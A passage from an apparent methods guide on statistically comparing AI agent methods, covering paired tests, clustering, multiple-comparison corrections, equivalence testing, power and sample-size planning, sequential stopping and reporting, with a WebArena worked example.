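The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of (A − a)(B − b). It is positive when the methods tend to succeed on the same tasks. An unpaired analysis leaves it out. If the two variances are equal, the share of the variance that pairing removes is the correlation between the scores.

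Miller estimates the standard error directly from the differences. With dᵢ as the difference on task i, d̄ as the average difference and n as the number of tasks,

paired standard error = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))).

Miller gives an example in which two scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, and says that pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a third. His own formula gives a reduction of half. The covariance is 1/24, so the variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12 with pairing, compared with 1/6 without it.

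### The 50 tasks, paired

Suppose search alone solves nine tasks and the policy alone solves five.

| | Policy passes | Policy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search passes | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Search fails | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Total | 18 | 32 | 50 |

The unpaired calculation uses only each method's total. The standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56/50 + 0.36 × 0.64/50) = 9.8 points, so the 95% interval for the eight-point lead is −11 to 27 points.

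In the paired calculation, the difference dᵢ is +1 on nine tasks, −1 on five and 0 on the other 36. The mean difference is 4/50 = 0.08, and the mean squared difference is 14/50 = 0.28. The variance is therefore 0.28 − 0.08² = 0.274, or 0.279 after dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The standard error is √(0.279/50) = 7.5 points, and the interval is 8 ± 15 points, or −7 to 23. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 87 tasks for the same precision.

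McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 14 tasks on which the methods disagree. If the methods were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a given method winning at least nine of them would be 3,473/16,384 = 0.212. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other method's favour gives p = 0.42.

If there were no difference between the methods, a split at least this uneven would occur 42% of the time. This does not mean there is a 42% chance that the methods are equal. The data are compatible with the policy being seven points better and with the search being 23 points better, so one run of each doesn't show which method is better on tasks of this kind. Even a clear result would apply only to this trained policy, because the researchers ran the training only once.

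The totals alone don't determine the answer. All three rows of this table have search at 22 and the policy at 18.

| Search alone | Policy alone | Paired 95% interval | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 ± 8 points | 0.125 |
| 9 | 5 | 8 ± 15 points | 0.42 |
| 22 | 18 | 8 ± 25 points | 0.64 |

In the last row, the methods never solve the same task, so the covariance is negative and the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one. In the first row, the interval just excludes zero (0.4 to 15.6), but the exact test gives p = 0.125. The exact test is safer here because four disagreements are too few for the normal formula. With one run per task, a four-task lead can never reach the 5% level in the exact test, because even the most favourable split, four to none, is not significant.

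Papers should therefore report how many tasks each method alone solved. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, does this for every pair of systems it compares. If a paper gives only totals, readers can estimate the paired standard error with a rule of thumb from Wang's comparisons of many model pairs. With one run per question, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For search, this rule gives 7.0 points, close to the 7.5 calculated here.

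### When pairing gains little

Pairing helps most when tasks differ greatly in difficulty and the same tasks are hard for both methods. *UserSWE* (2026) tests eleven coding agents on 72 tasks with simulated users. Average scores varied far more across tasks (standard deviation 0.283) than across agents (0.073). Without pairing, the variation between tasks would make most of the differences between agents hard to detect.

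Pairing helps little if the two methods are good at different things. Search might do well on tasks where it can test many candidate fixes, and the policy on tasks that resemble its training data. Pairing also helps little if run noise dominates. Miller notes that chance in one method's answers is unrelated to chance in the other's, so the covariance comes only from the success probabilities. If both methods have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, meaning that differences between tasks account for 30% of the variance in outcomes, the correlation between single runs cannot exceed 0.3. Pairing then removes at most 30% of the variance, which narrows the interval by no more than about a sixth.

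Repeated runs raise that ceiling. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models 16 times on each of 84 game-development tasks. For a typical pair of models, the smallest true difference it could detect 80% of the time was 9.2 points with pairing and 18.3 without. The two models' separate intervals overlapped in all 78 pairs, but the paired analysis found a difference in 34.

### Several runs per task

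When there are several runs, the evaluator should first average each method's results within each task. If search passes a task in seven of ten runs and the policy in four, that task contributes one difference, 0.3. The analysis then uses the 50 differences, one per task, however many runs produced them. The two methods can have different numbers of runs.

A paired bootstrap resamples whole tasks, keeps both methods' results for each drawn task together, and takes its interval from the average differences. A paired permutation test gives a p-value:

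1. Toss a coin for each task and reverse the sign of its difference on heads, as if the methods' labels had been swapped.
2. Average the 50 differences.
3. Repeat many times and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

When each method has one pass or fail per task, this test is the same as McNemar's exact test. Tasks on which both methods got the same result have a difference of zero, so reversing the sign changes nothing. There are 16,384 ways to assign signs to the other 14 differences, and 6,946 of them give either method a lead of four or more tasks, so p is again 0.42.

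*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) ran each agent configuration five times on 40 tax cases and averaged the five results for each case before resampling cases and permuting labels.

Treating each run as a separate task makes the standard error much too small. Suppose the researchers run both methods ten times on each of the 50 tasks, and the averages remain 44% and 36%. If they pair the first run of search with the first run of the policy on each task, and so on, they get 500 differences with a variance of about 0.279. The standard error then appears to be √(0.279/500) = 2.4 points, which gives an interval of 8 ± 5 points and a p-value of about 0.0007.

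But the 500 differences come from only 50 tasks. Run noise of 4.7 points per score corresponds to a variance of about 0.11 per task for each method, or 0.22 for the difference. The remaining 0.059 of the variance in the differences comes from real variation in the methods' relative strength from task to task, which repeating runs cannot reduce. With ten runs, the variance of a task's average difference is 0.059 + 0.22/10 = 0.081. The correct standard error is √(0.081/50) = 4.0 points, so the interval is 8 ± 8 points and the evidence for a difference is borderline, with p about 0.05.

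The same figures show how pairing and repeated runs work together.

| Half-width of the 95% interval | One run of each method | Ten runs of each method |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 19 points | 15 points |
| Paired | 15 points | 8 points |

Wang finds the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 with both. Pairing removes the variation in task difficulty that the models share, and averaging removes the noise between runs, so using only one leaves the other source of error in place.

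### Tasks that come in groups

The 50 tasks may not be independent of each other. Several bugs from one repository, for example, can all suit the same method. Miller's clustered formula allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring:

clustered standard error = √(sum over groups of (sum of dᵢ − d̄ in the group)²) / n.

Suppose the tasks come from ten repositories with five tasks each. Three repositories each contain three of the nine tasks that only search solves, and a fourth repository contains all five tasks that only the policy solves. The differences within each repository then add up to +3 in three repositories, −5 in one and 0 in the other six. Subtracting the mean difference for five tasks, 5 × 0.08 = 0.4, leaves 2.6, −5.4 and −0.4 respectively. The squares of these ten values add up to 50.4, so the standard error is √50.4/50 ≈ 0.14, or 14 points, almost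 twice the 7.5 points for independent tasks.

The effect of grouping on standard errors varies widely between benchmarks. In Miller's data, grouping tripled the standard error of a single model's score on DROP, which has many questions about each passage. Turkel and colleagues built their 84 tasks in 11 shared game worlds, and grouping by world raised standard errors by only 6% on average.

A permutation test can account for groups of related tasks by reversing the sign of all the differences in a group together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software environments, has 14 families of related tasks and therefore 16,384 possible sign assignments. In its comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, only 24 of these assignments gave a difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.0015). In the comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 did (p = 0.59).

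### Conditions to hold equal

Pairing removes the effect of task difficulty but not of differences in how the evaluator ran the methods. An evaluator comparing search with a trained policy should match the following:

- Base model: search runs on the same model from which the policy's training started.
- Prompts: both methods get the same task instructions. Extra prompts that search needs, for example to score nodes, are part of the method.
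- Tools: both can run the same commands, with the same output limits.
- Starting states: every attempt begins from the same files, software versions and data.
- Scorer: the same tests or judge, in the same version, decide what counts as a success.
- Time limits and hardware: both have the same deadlines, memory and processing power, within whatever total budget the comparison sets.

Differences in scaffold or computing resources can change scores by more than the effects that papers report. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point gap in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the most and least generous computing resources. For version 4.0, the maintainers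 of Terminal-Bench first ran the tasks with ample resources, then set limits high enough not to affect the scores.

Less visible differences also affect results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran the same models in three scaffolds, only one of which stopped commands after 30 seconds. In two of the scaffolds, the agent's version of Node, which runs JavaScript, also differed from the grader's. This mismatch caused 13 attempts to fail because the grader crashed after the agent rebuilt a component.

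The conditions to match depend on the question. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compares scaffolds, so it fixes the tasks, model, serving software, context window (how much text the model can take in), deadline and set of seeds. It lets each scaffold keep its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules, since those are what it compares. When comparing search with training, the evaluator can also run the search on the trained model. Results for the base and trained models, each with and without search, show whether the two improvements add up.

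### Random seeds and saved states

In principle, pairing could also reduce run noise. Simulation researchers do this with common random numbers, giving both versions of a simulation the same random inputs so that good or bad luck affects both. The variance formula is the same, but the covariance comes from shared random inputs instead of shared tasks.

Suppose two models answer a question with a single word and are right with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If they sample their answers independently, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them is right. If they share a random number between 0 and 1, and each is right when the number is below its own probability, that chance falls to 10%. The average difference between their scores is still 0.1, but its variance falls from 0.49 to 0.09.

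*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of having real models share the random numbers used to generate each token. Sharing reduced the number of samples needed to compare two small Llama models with a given accuracy by 40% on multiple-choice computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but sharing made no difference for very different models because their scores were essentially uncorrelated.

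A tree search and a trained policy are likely to be in that last group, even if they started from the same model. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not which event uses each one. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated epidemic. Adding a placebo vaccine should change nothing, but checking whether the vaccine works uses up one random number per person. Every later event then gets a different number, and the simulations with and without the placebo diverge. The paper's remedy is to calculate each random number from the identity of the event, such as a particular contact between two people on a given day.

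Agents rarely have such matching events. The hundredth token might be part of an abandoned branch in a search but part of a shell command in the policy's run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even two runs of the same agent often diverge early. Using the same seed for both methods doesn't harm an estimate of their average difference, but it may not reduce noise.

Randomness outside the agent is easier to share between methods. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines paired rollouts in which both agents get the same task state, the same responses from external services and the same random events in the environment, while each model samples its text independently. *UserSWE* similarly fixes the simulated user's behaviour for each task before any agent runs.

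Restoring two runs from the same saved state also removes differences that would have arisen before that point. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents cope when something changes while they work. The researchers stopped each agent partway, saved its history and workspace, and restored them twice, once with the change and once without it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. If the runs had been separate from the start, earlier differences could have caused part of this gap. The two continuations still sample independently after the restore, so a small gap could be chance, but this one is very large, and all 17 systems did worse after the change.

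In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) used the same technique to compare two versions of a model, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. They let each version act in ALFWorld's simulated households until it was exactly two correct actions from success. They then restored that state twice and gave each version two actions to finish. The reinforcement-learning version reached such states about six times as often and was also better at finishing from identical ones.

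An evaluator could start search and the policy from the same intermediate states, but the comparison would then measure how well each method finishes from those states, not how well it does on whole tasks. The comparison should include states that both methods reached, because states reached by only one may favor that method. Attempts that never reach a suitable state also have to count as failures in any claim about overall success. When Liu and Qian left out these attempts, one of their main estimates changed sign, though with a wide interval.

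### Many comparisons at once

When there is no real difference between methods, a 5% significance threshold produces a false alarm in one comparison in twenty, on average. Across 20 independent comparisons without real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so testing each pair on four benchmarks makes 180 comparisons.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared real. Each p-value's threshold is 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of comparisons. The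 evaluator finds the largest p-value below its threshold and treats that difference and all those with smaller p-values as real.

Suppose an evaluator compares search with the policy on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| X | 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| Y | 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| Z | 0.420 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

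W, X and Y are all significant both without a correction and under Benjamini-Hochberg. Under Holm, only W is significant, because X fails and the procedure stops there. Holm suits a paper whose main claim would fail if one result were false, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits screening many methods.

In *OpenGameEval*, Holm's correction reduced the number of model pairs with a significant difference from 34 to 15. In *evalci*, a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) applied the same correction to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairs. Only total scores were public, so the test was unpaired. A paired test might have found some of those three gaps significant.

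The correction has to include every comparison the researchers made, even those they don't publish. They can keep the correction smaller by naming a few main comparisons in advance. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which tests how tool design affects agents, chose seven main comparisons before looking at its combined results and treated the rest as secondary.

Corrections for multiple comparisons are especially demanding when each method has only a few training seeds. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes six main comparisons, using eight paired seeds per method with the starting model and data order matched. With eight seeds, the lowest possible p-value in a two-sided sign-flip test is 2/2⁸ = 0.0078. Multiplied by six, this is 0.047, just below the 0.05 threshold for a single comparison to pass Holm's first step. With seven seeds,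 the lowest corrected value would be 0.094, so no comparison could pass even if one method won on every seed.

### No significant difference is not equality

The interval still includes a 23-point advantage for search, so the McNemar result of p = 0.42 doesn't show that search and the policy are equally good. Papers sometimes treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no difference. *Terminal Agents* found no significant difference in any of six comparisons between two variants of a model, with one run per task, and concluded that the variants show no directional difference in success rate. The tests show only that no difference was detected. By contrast, *Using Action-Conditioned Lookahead in a Learned Game Policy* (2026), which compares ways to continue training a game-playing agent, pairs results by three seeds and notes that failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence.

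Showing equivalence takes a different test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If the margin is five points, one test has to rule out that search is better by five points or more, and a second has to rule out that the policy is better by that much. If each test uses a 5% significance level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

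In the example, the 90% interval is 8 ± 1.645 × 7.5, or −4 to 20 points, so the methods fail the equivalence test. They would fail even if they had tied. If each had solved 20 of the 50 tasks in one run, including seven that the other did not, the interval would be −12 to +12 points, too wide to establish equivalence even within ten points. With ten runs of each method, a tie would give an interval of about −7 to +7 points.

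If the trained policy is much cheaper to run than search, a user may only need to know that it is not much worse. A non-inferiority test checks this, using only one side of the margin. *Callability Is Not Operability* uses one with a preset margin of 0.10 to check that a new tool design doesn't make agents worse at finding the right tools. In the 50-task example, the policy could be up to 20 points worse than search, so it would also fail a non-inferiority test with that margin.

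An evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the interval, because afterward they can always pick one wide enough to contain it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds two useful practices. The first is to compare a model with itself, using two independent sets of answers, to confirm that the procedure finds no difference when there is none. The second is to state how large a change the test could have missed whenever it detects nothing.

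Two methods with similar averages can still perform differently on individual tasks. In *OpenGameEval*, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by only 0.1 points overall. But with 16 attempts each, their success rates differed significantly on 17 of the 84 tasks, eight favouring one model and nine the other. In simulations of pairs with identical success rates, fewer than one task on average showed a significant difference.

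## How many tasks, runs and training seeds to use

Search's eight-point lead on the 50 tasks was inconclusive, and an evaluator could have predicted this before running anything by calculating the comparison's power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. One run of each method on these tasks gives a paired standard error of about 7.5 points, so a lead has to reach about 15 points to be significant at the 5% level. If search is really eight points better, the power is less than 20%, and the leads that are significant will be reported as about 19 points on average, more than twice the true lead.

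### Runs needed on fixed tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs when the tasks stay the same. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ and each agent runs n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true difference Δ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, Δ therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

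n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gain takes 15.7 × (1.5/2)² = 8.8 runs per agent, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a one-point gain takes four times as many, or 36. The columns show the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from the ten-run experiments on SWE-bench Verified.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
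| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the power to 95% increases the 9 runs to 15.

The smallest entries need the most caution, because the formula treats σ as known. An evaluator can detect a ten-point gap with one run of each agent only by taking σ from earlier repeated runs of similar agents. With two runs each and σ estimated from those four scores, a t test would detect a five-point gain about 45% of the time instead of 80%. Where the formula gives nine runs, estimating σ raises the requirement only to ten.

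The table also covers only run noise on those 500 tasks. Thirty-six runs can establish a one-point gain on those tasks, but not whether it would hold on others. On 50 tasks, where run noise is about 4.7 points, it takes 6 runs per method to establish an eight-point difference and 87 to establish a two-point difference.

### More tasks or more runs

For a claim about tasks of the same kind, the evaluator has to count task noise too. With N tasks and m runs of each method, the paired difference has

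variance = (t² + (sA² + sB²)/m) / N.

Here t² is the variance of the true differences pᵢ − qᵢ across tasks, or how much the methods' relative strength changes from task to task. The within-task variances sA² and sB² are the averages of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). The table uses t² = 0.02 and sA² = sB² = 0.12. For a search method, one attempt is one entire search.

| Tasks | Runs per method | Attempts per method | Standard error | Difference detected 80% of the time |
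|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.1 points | 14.3 points |

With a total of 500 attempts, running new tasks is slightly better than repeating the same ones, because only the number of tasks, N, divides t². If the benchmark has just 100 tasks, running each task five times instead of once cuts the error almost in half, but no number of runs could bring it below 1.4 points.

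Miller solves the same equation for N. In his example without run noise, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, or 727 after correcting the variance from 1/9 to 1/12.

New tasks are not always free. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the best number of runs for a single score when each new problem has a cost of its own. The same algebra for a paired difference gives

m = √((sA² + sB²)/t² × cost of a new task / cost of one attempt by both methods).

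With the values above, the ratio of variances is 12. If writing and checking a task costs three times as much as running both methods on it once, the best m is √36 = 6. If new tasks cost nothing, the best m is 1.

The best mix of tasks, runs and seeds depends on how much variance each contributes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in MMLU scores, so its plan uses every available question before varying the wording of the prompt. Repeating the same call is a poor use of money in that case. When agents are compared on the same tasks, much of the variation in task difficulty cancels, so repeated runs become more valuable.

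The two methods can also have different numbers of runs. If search uses 50 rollouts per attempt and the policy uses one, and their within-task variances are equal, it is most efficient to run the policy √50, or about seven, times as often as search. With 100 tasks, running each method twice takes 102 rollouts per task and gives a standard error of 3.7 points. Running the policy 14 times instead of twice raises the total to 114 rollouts per task and lowers the standard error to 3.0 points.

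Tasks do not all need the same number of runs. A task that an agent always solves contributes no run noise, so repeating it is wasteful. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) assigns more rollouts to the tasks with noisier outcomes. Across 107 combinations of benchmark and model checkpoint, this reduced the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average, depending on the budget. Equal allocation would need roughly 15% to 50% more rollouts to match that. The final score still has to be an average of the per-task averages, or the noisy tasks will count for more.

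### When training seeds are scarce

When both methods involve training, the formula for n works with seeds in place of runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that establishing its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. If those estimates assume 80% power, the standard deviation across seeds is about five points. A search on a fixed model has no training seed, so a trained method compared with it needs about half as many seeds, provided run noise and task noise are small.

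Koyluoglu used only two seeds per setting but could still estimate seed noise by averaging over 84 pairs from different combinations of method, batch size and learning rate. A single pair would have given a very poor estimate. The two seeds differed by 0.90 points on average. For normally distributed noise, the expected gap between two draws is 1.13 standard deviations, so the score from a single training run has a standard deviation of 0.80 points. A difference between two methods at one batch setting then has to exceed 1.56 points to be significant, and only two of his ten gains did. The average gain over all ten settings was 0.64 points, with a standard error of only 0.25. This is good evidence that the method helps on average, though the evidence for most individual settings is weak. Some pairs of seeds also differed by much more than a standard deviation of 0.80 would suggest.

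Researchers can also match seeds between methods, but this doesn't always help. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained its method and DAPO with the same three seeds. The gains over DAPO were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, and the paired t interval is 1.6 to 4.7. An unpaired interval from the same six scores would be 2.4 to 3.9. The seeds that gave one method higher scores didn't do the same for the other, so pairing removed no noise and left fewer degrees of freedom. The researchers couldn't have known this in advance, and it would not be legitimate to choose the narrower interval after seeing the results.

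Evaluating the same training run more times does not replace training with another seed. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) averages the last five scheduled evaluations of each training run, so the result depends less on any single checkpoint. It then calculates uncertainty from the three seeds alone, because evaluations from the same training run are not independent.

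Training a model takes far more rollouts than running it on the tasks, so it makes sense to run each trained model many times. If training takes 16,000 rollouts, one run over 50 tasks takes 50 rollouts, run noise is 4.7 points and seed noise is 2 points, the square-root rule gives √(4.7²/2² × 16,000/50), or about 42 runs per trained model.

### Planning the comparison

The evaluator first decides which kind of task to study, whether the question is about one trained model or a training recipe, how much computation search may use, and the smallest difference that would matter. Which method wins can depend on the search budget. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) runs several attempts in parallel, and at chosen steps drops those that a learned value function rates low and copies those it rates high. It overtakes GRPO as its run-time computation increases. An evaluator who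 raises the budget until search wins, and then publishes that budget, has used the results to choose one that favours search. Like ReSCALE, Agentic Monte Carlo has its own training seed.

The evaluator next runs a pilot, for example 30 tasks with three runs of each method. Wang recommends estimating within-task variances from the individual tasks. To estimate t², the evaluator takes the variance of the 30 average differences and subtracts (sA² + sB²)/3. If tasks come in groups, Miller advises drawing whole groups. Repeated runs are essential even if outcomes look stable. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five outcomes always agreed, one run per task would give the exact score, but the evaluator can't know that they agree without repeating some tasks.

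Thirty tasks give only a rough estimate of t², so the evaluator should also calculate the standard error with a larger value. If t² is 0.06 instead of 0.02, the standard error rises from 2.3 to 2.4 points for 500 tasks run once each, and from 2.6 to 3.3 points for 100 tasks run five times each. Using more tasks is therefore also safer than repeating fewer tasks. The evaluator should not base the size of the main study on the lead seen in the pilot, because that lead is noisy and people tend to continue with pilots that look promising.

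Old results from similar methods can replace a pilot. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmark results to find how few tasks would have led to the same decision as the full set. These task counts describe the completed results and do not predict performance on new tasks.

Before the main study, the evaluator compares a method with itself. Kaplan sampled 40 model variants twice each on three sets of questions. The 95% intervals for the difference between the two samples excluded zero for two, one and none of the 40 variants on the three sets, and chance alone would produce about two per set. With ten runs of search, an evaluator can split them into two groups of five, treat the groups as different methods, and run the whole analysis on them. Passing one such check is weak evidence that the analysis is sound, because an analysis with a 20%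 false-alarm rate would still pass 80% of the time.

The check is most useful when the two copies run on different days or machines. Kaplan's scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between servers. The check cannot catch the mistake of counting runs as tasks, because a method's true difference from itself is zero on every task, so t² is zero and the mistake does no harm. To catch that mistake, the evaluator can take real results from both methods, randomly swap the method labels task by task while keeping all runs of a task together, and count how often the analysis finds a difference.

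Using the variances, the evaluator chooses the number of tasks (N), runs (m) and training seeds so that the smallest difference that matters is at least 2.8 standard errors. For 90% power, Kaplan multiplies that difference by 1.16.

Then the evaluator writes down the main comparison, the test, how crashes and timeouts will be treated, and how much tuning each method gets. Tuning can matter more than the method. In one of Koyluoglu's settings, ordinary GRPO scored 41.0% at one learning rate and 36.9% at twice that rate. If both methods had used the same learning rate, his average gain would have been 0.26 or 1.31 points, depending on the rate. The main runs start only after this plan is written, and the two methods alternate so that a change in the servers affects both.

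### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the evaluator checks the p-value after every ten tasks and stops as soon as it is below 0.05. If the methods are equally good, each check is another chance to find a significant lead by luck, and stopping there means later tasks can't reverse it. With normally distributed data, five equally spaced checks raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. Training two more seeds because p came out at 0.07 also raises the false-alarm rate.

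A sequential test allows early stopping without inflating the false-alarm rate. The simplest version fixes the number of checks and uses a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced checks, stopping only if p is below about 0.016 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

Other tests allow a check after every task. One works like a bet. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever search alone solves a task, and halves it whenever the policy alone does. If the methods are equally good and the tasks come in random order, both events are equally likely, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. To test for a difference in either direction, the evaluator adds a second bet on the policy and raises the threshold for both bets from 20 to 40. On the 50 tasks, nine wins and five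 losses leave search's stake at 1.5⁹ × 0.5⁵ = 1.2, far below the threshold.

This freedom means that borderline cases need more data. Search would have to win ten disagreements in a row to reach 40, whereas a fixed two-sided test needs six. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that closely matched models may need almost the full benchmark anyway. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that a repeat of the study may stop at a different point.

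*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) defends a Bayesian approach because the updated probabilities depend only on the data and the prior, not on why the evaluator stopped. That is correct if the model and prior are right, but it does not limit how often an evaluator who stops when the results look favourable will report a false difference. A safer rule is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, regardless of which method leads. This rule needs a minimum number of tasks, because the usual paired interval has zero width if both methods get the same result on each of the first ten tasks.

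### Plans for two budgets

Repeated runs can be expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours for the 80 benchmark runs they hosted themselves, or 44 per run. At that rate, detecting a two-point difference between two agents, with 9 runs of each, takes about 790 GPU-hours, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 3,150. Many groups cannot pay for that much compute, but they can choose a claim that needs fewer runs.

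Both plans below assume that search uses 50 rollouts per attempt, each training run uses 16,000 rollouts, and seed noise is 2 points. The within-task and between-task variances are the same as before.

| | Small budget | Medium budget |
|---|---|---|
| Trainings of the policy | 1, already available | 5 |
| Tasks | 200 | 300 |
| Runs of search | 1 | 3 |
| Runs of each trained policy | 7 | 4 |
| Total rollouts | 11,400 | 131,000 |
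| Standard error | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Difference detected 80% of the time | 7.9 points | 4.9 points |

The small plan can support a claim that this search and this trained model differ on tasks of this kind, if the true gap is about eight points or more. Its standard error leaves out seed noise because the plan cannot support a claim about the training recipe. The medium plan can support such a claim. If seed noise is five points instead of two, the medium plan can detect only differences of about 7.5 points or more, so the estimate of seed noise matters more than any other input.

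A study with only one run of each method on 50 tasks has 80% power to detect a difference of 21 points. It is a pilot, but still worth publishing with the result for each task so that others can use it to plan their own studies.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge a comparison if the report gives them:

- the exact claim: these tasks or tasks like them, this trained model or the recipe;
- the number of tasks, groups of related tasks, runs and training seeds, and any exclusions;
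- the outcome of every run on every task, which allows a paired analysis;
- the difference with its interval, and which sources of chance the interval covers;
- the base model, tools and scorer, and whether the researchers ran the rival methods themselves;
- tokens per attempt for each method, and the computation used for training and tuning;
- how many versions they tried, and on which tasks they picked the winner;
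- the planned sample size and the rule for stopping.

### A two-point lead on WebArena

*Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Monte Carlo tree search to web navigation. Each branch is a short plan in words, such as filtering results by price, which a separate component turns into clicks and typing. The paper tests the method on WebArena, which has 812 tasks built from 241 templates. The table shows success rates for Plan-MCTS and two earlier tree searches, all using GPT-4o.

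| | Shopping | Shop admin | GitLab | Map | Reddit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-MCTS | 43.6% | 40.5% | 33.7% | 24.6% | 54.1% | 39.2% |
| WebPilot | 36.9% | 24.7% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 64.1% | 37.2% |
| Branch-and-Browse | 34.6% | 26.4% | 36.7% | 46.8% | 50.9% | 35.8% |

Plan-MCTS leads WebPilot by two points, or about 16 tasks. Wang's rule of thumb gives a paired standard error of about 1.7 points for one run of each, so the confidence interval for the lead runs from roughly −1 to 5. Tasks from the same template resemble each other, which could raise the standard error to as much as 3.1 points if every template has the same number of tasks. The scores don't show which method is better. Plan-MCTS's 3.4-point lead over Branch-and-Browse is at most two standard errors.

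The lead also depends on the mix of tasks. Plan-MCTS is well ahead of WebPilot on the two shopping categories and behind on the other three. If all five categories count equally, WebPilot comes first with 39.8%, followed by Plan-MCTS with 39.3% and Branch-and-Browse with 39.1%.

*WebOperator* (2025), which presents another tree search method, lists the same 37.2% and 35.8% for the two rivals. This suggests that both papers took the scores from earlier publications, in which case differences in setup could also explain a two-point gap. WebOperator scored 54.6% with GPT-4o. Chance cannot explain its 15-point lead over Plan-MCTS, though a different scaffold or search budget could. These published scores contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that Plan-MCTS is the state of the art.

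Searching over plans may still be a good idea. To test it, an evaluator would compare two versions of one agent that differ only in whether they search over plans or single actions. If the true gain were two points and the variances were those assumed above, detecting it with 80% power would take 12 runs of each version on all 812 tasks. If t² were above 0.041, no number of runs on those tasks would reach 80% power, and the evaluator would need more tasks.
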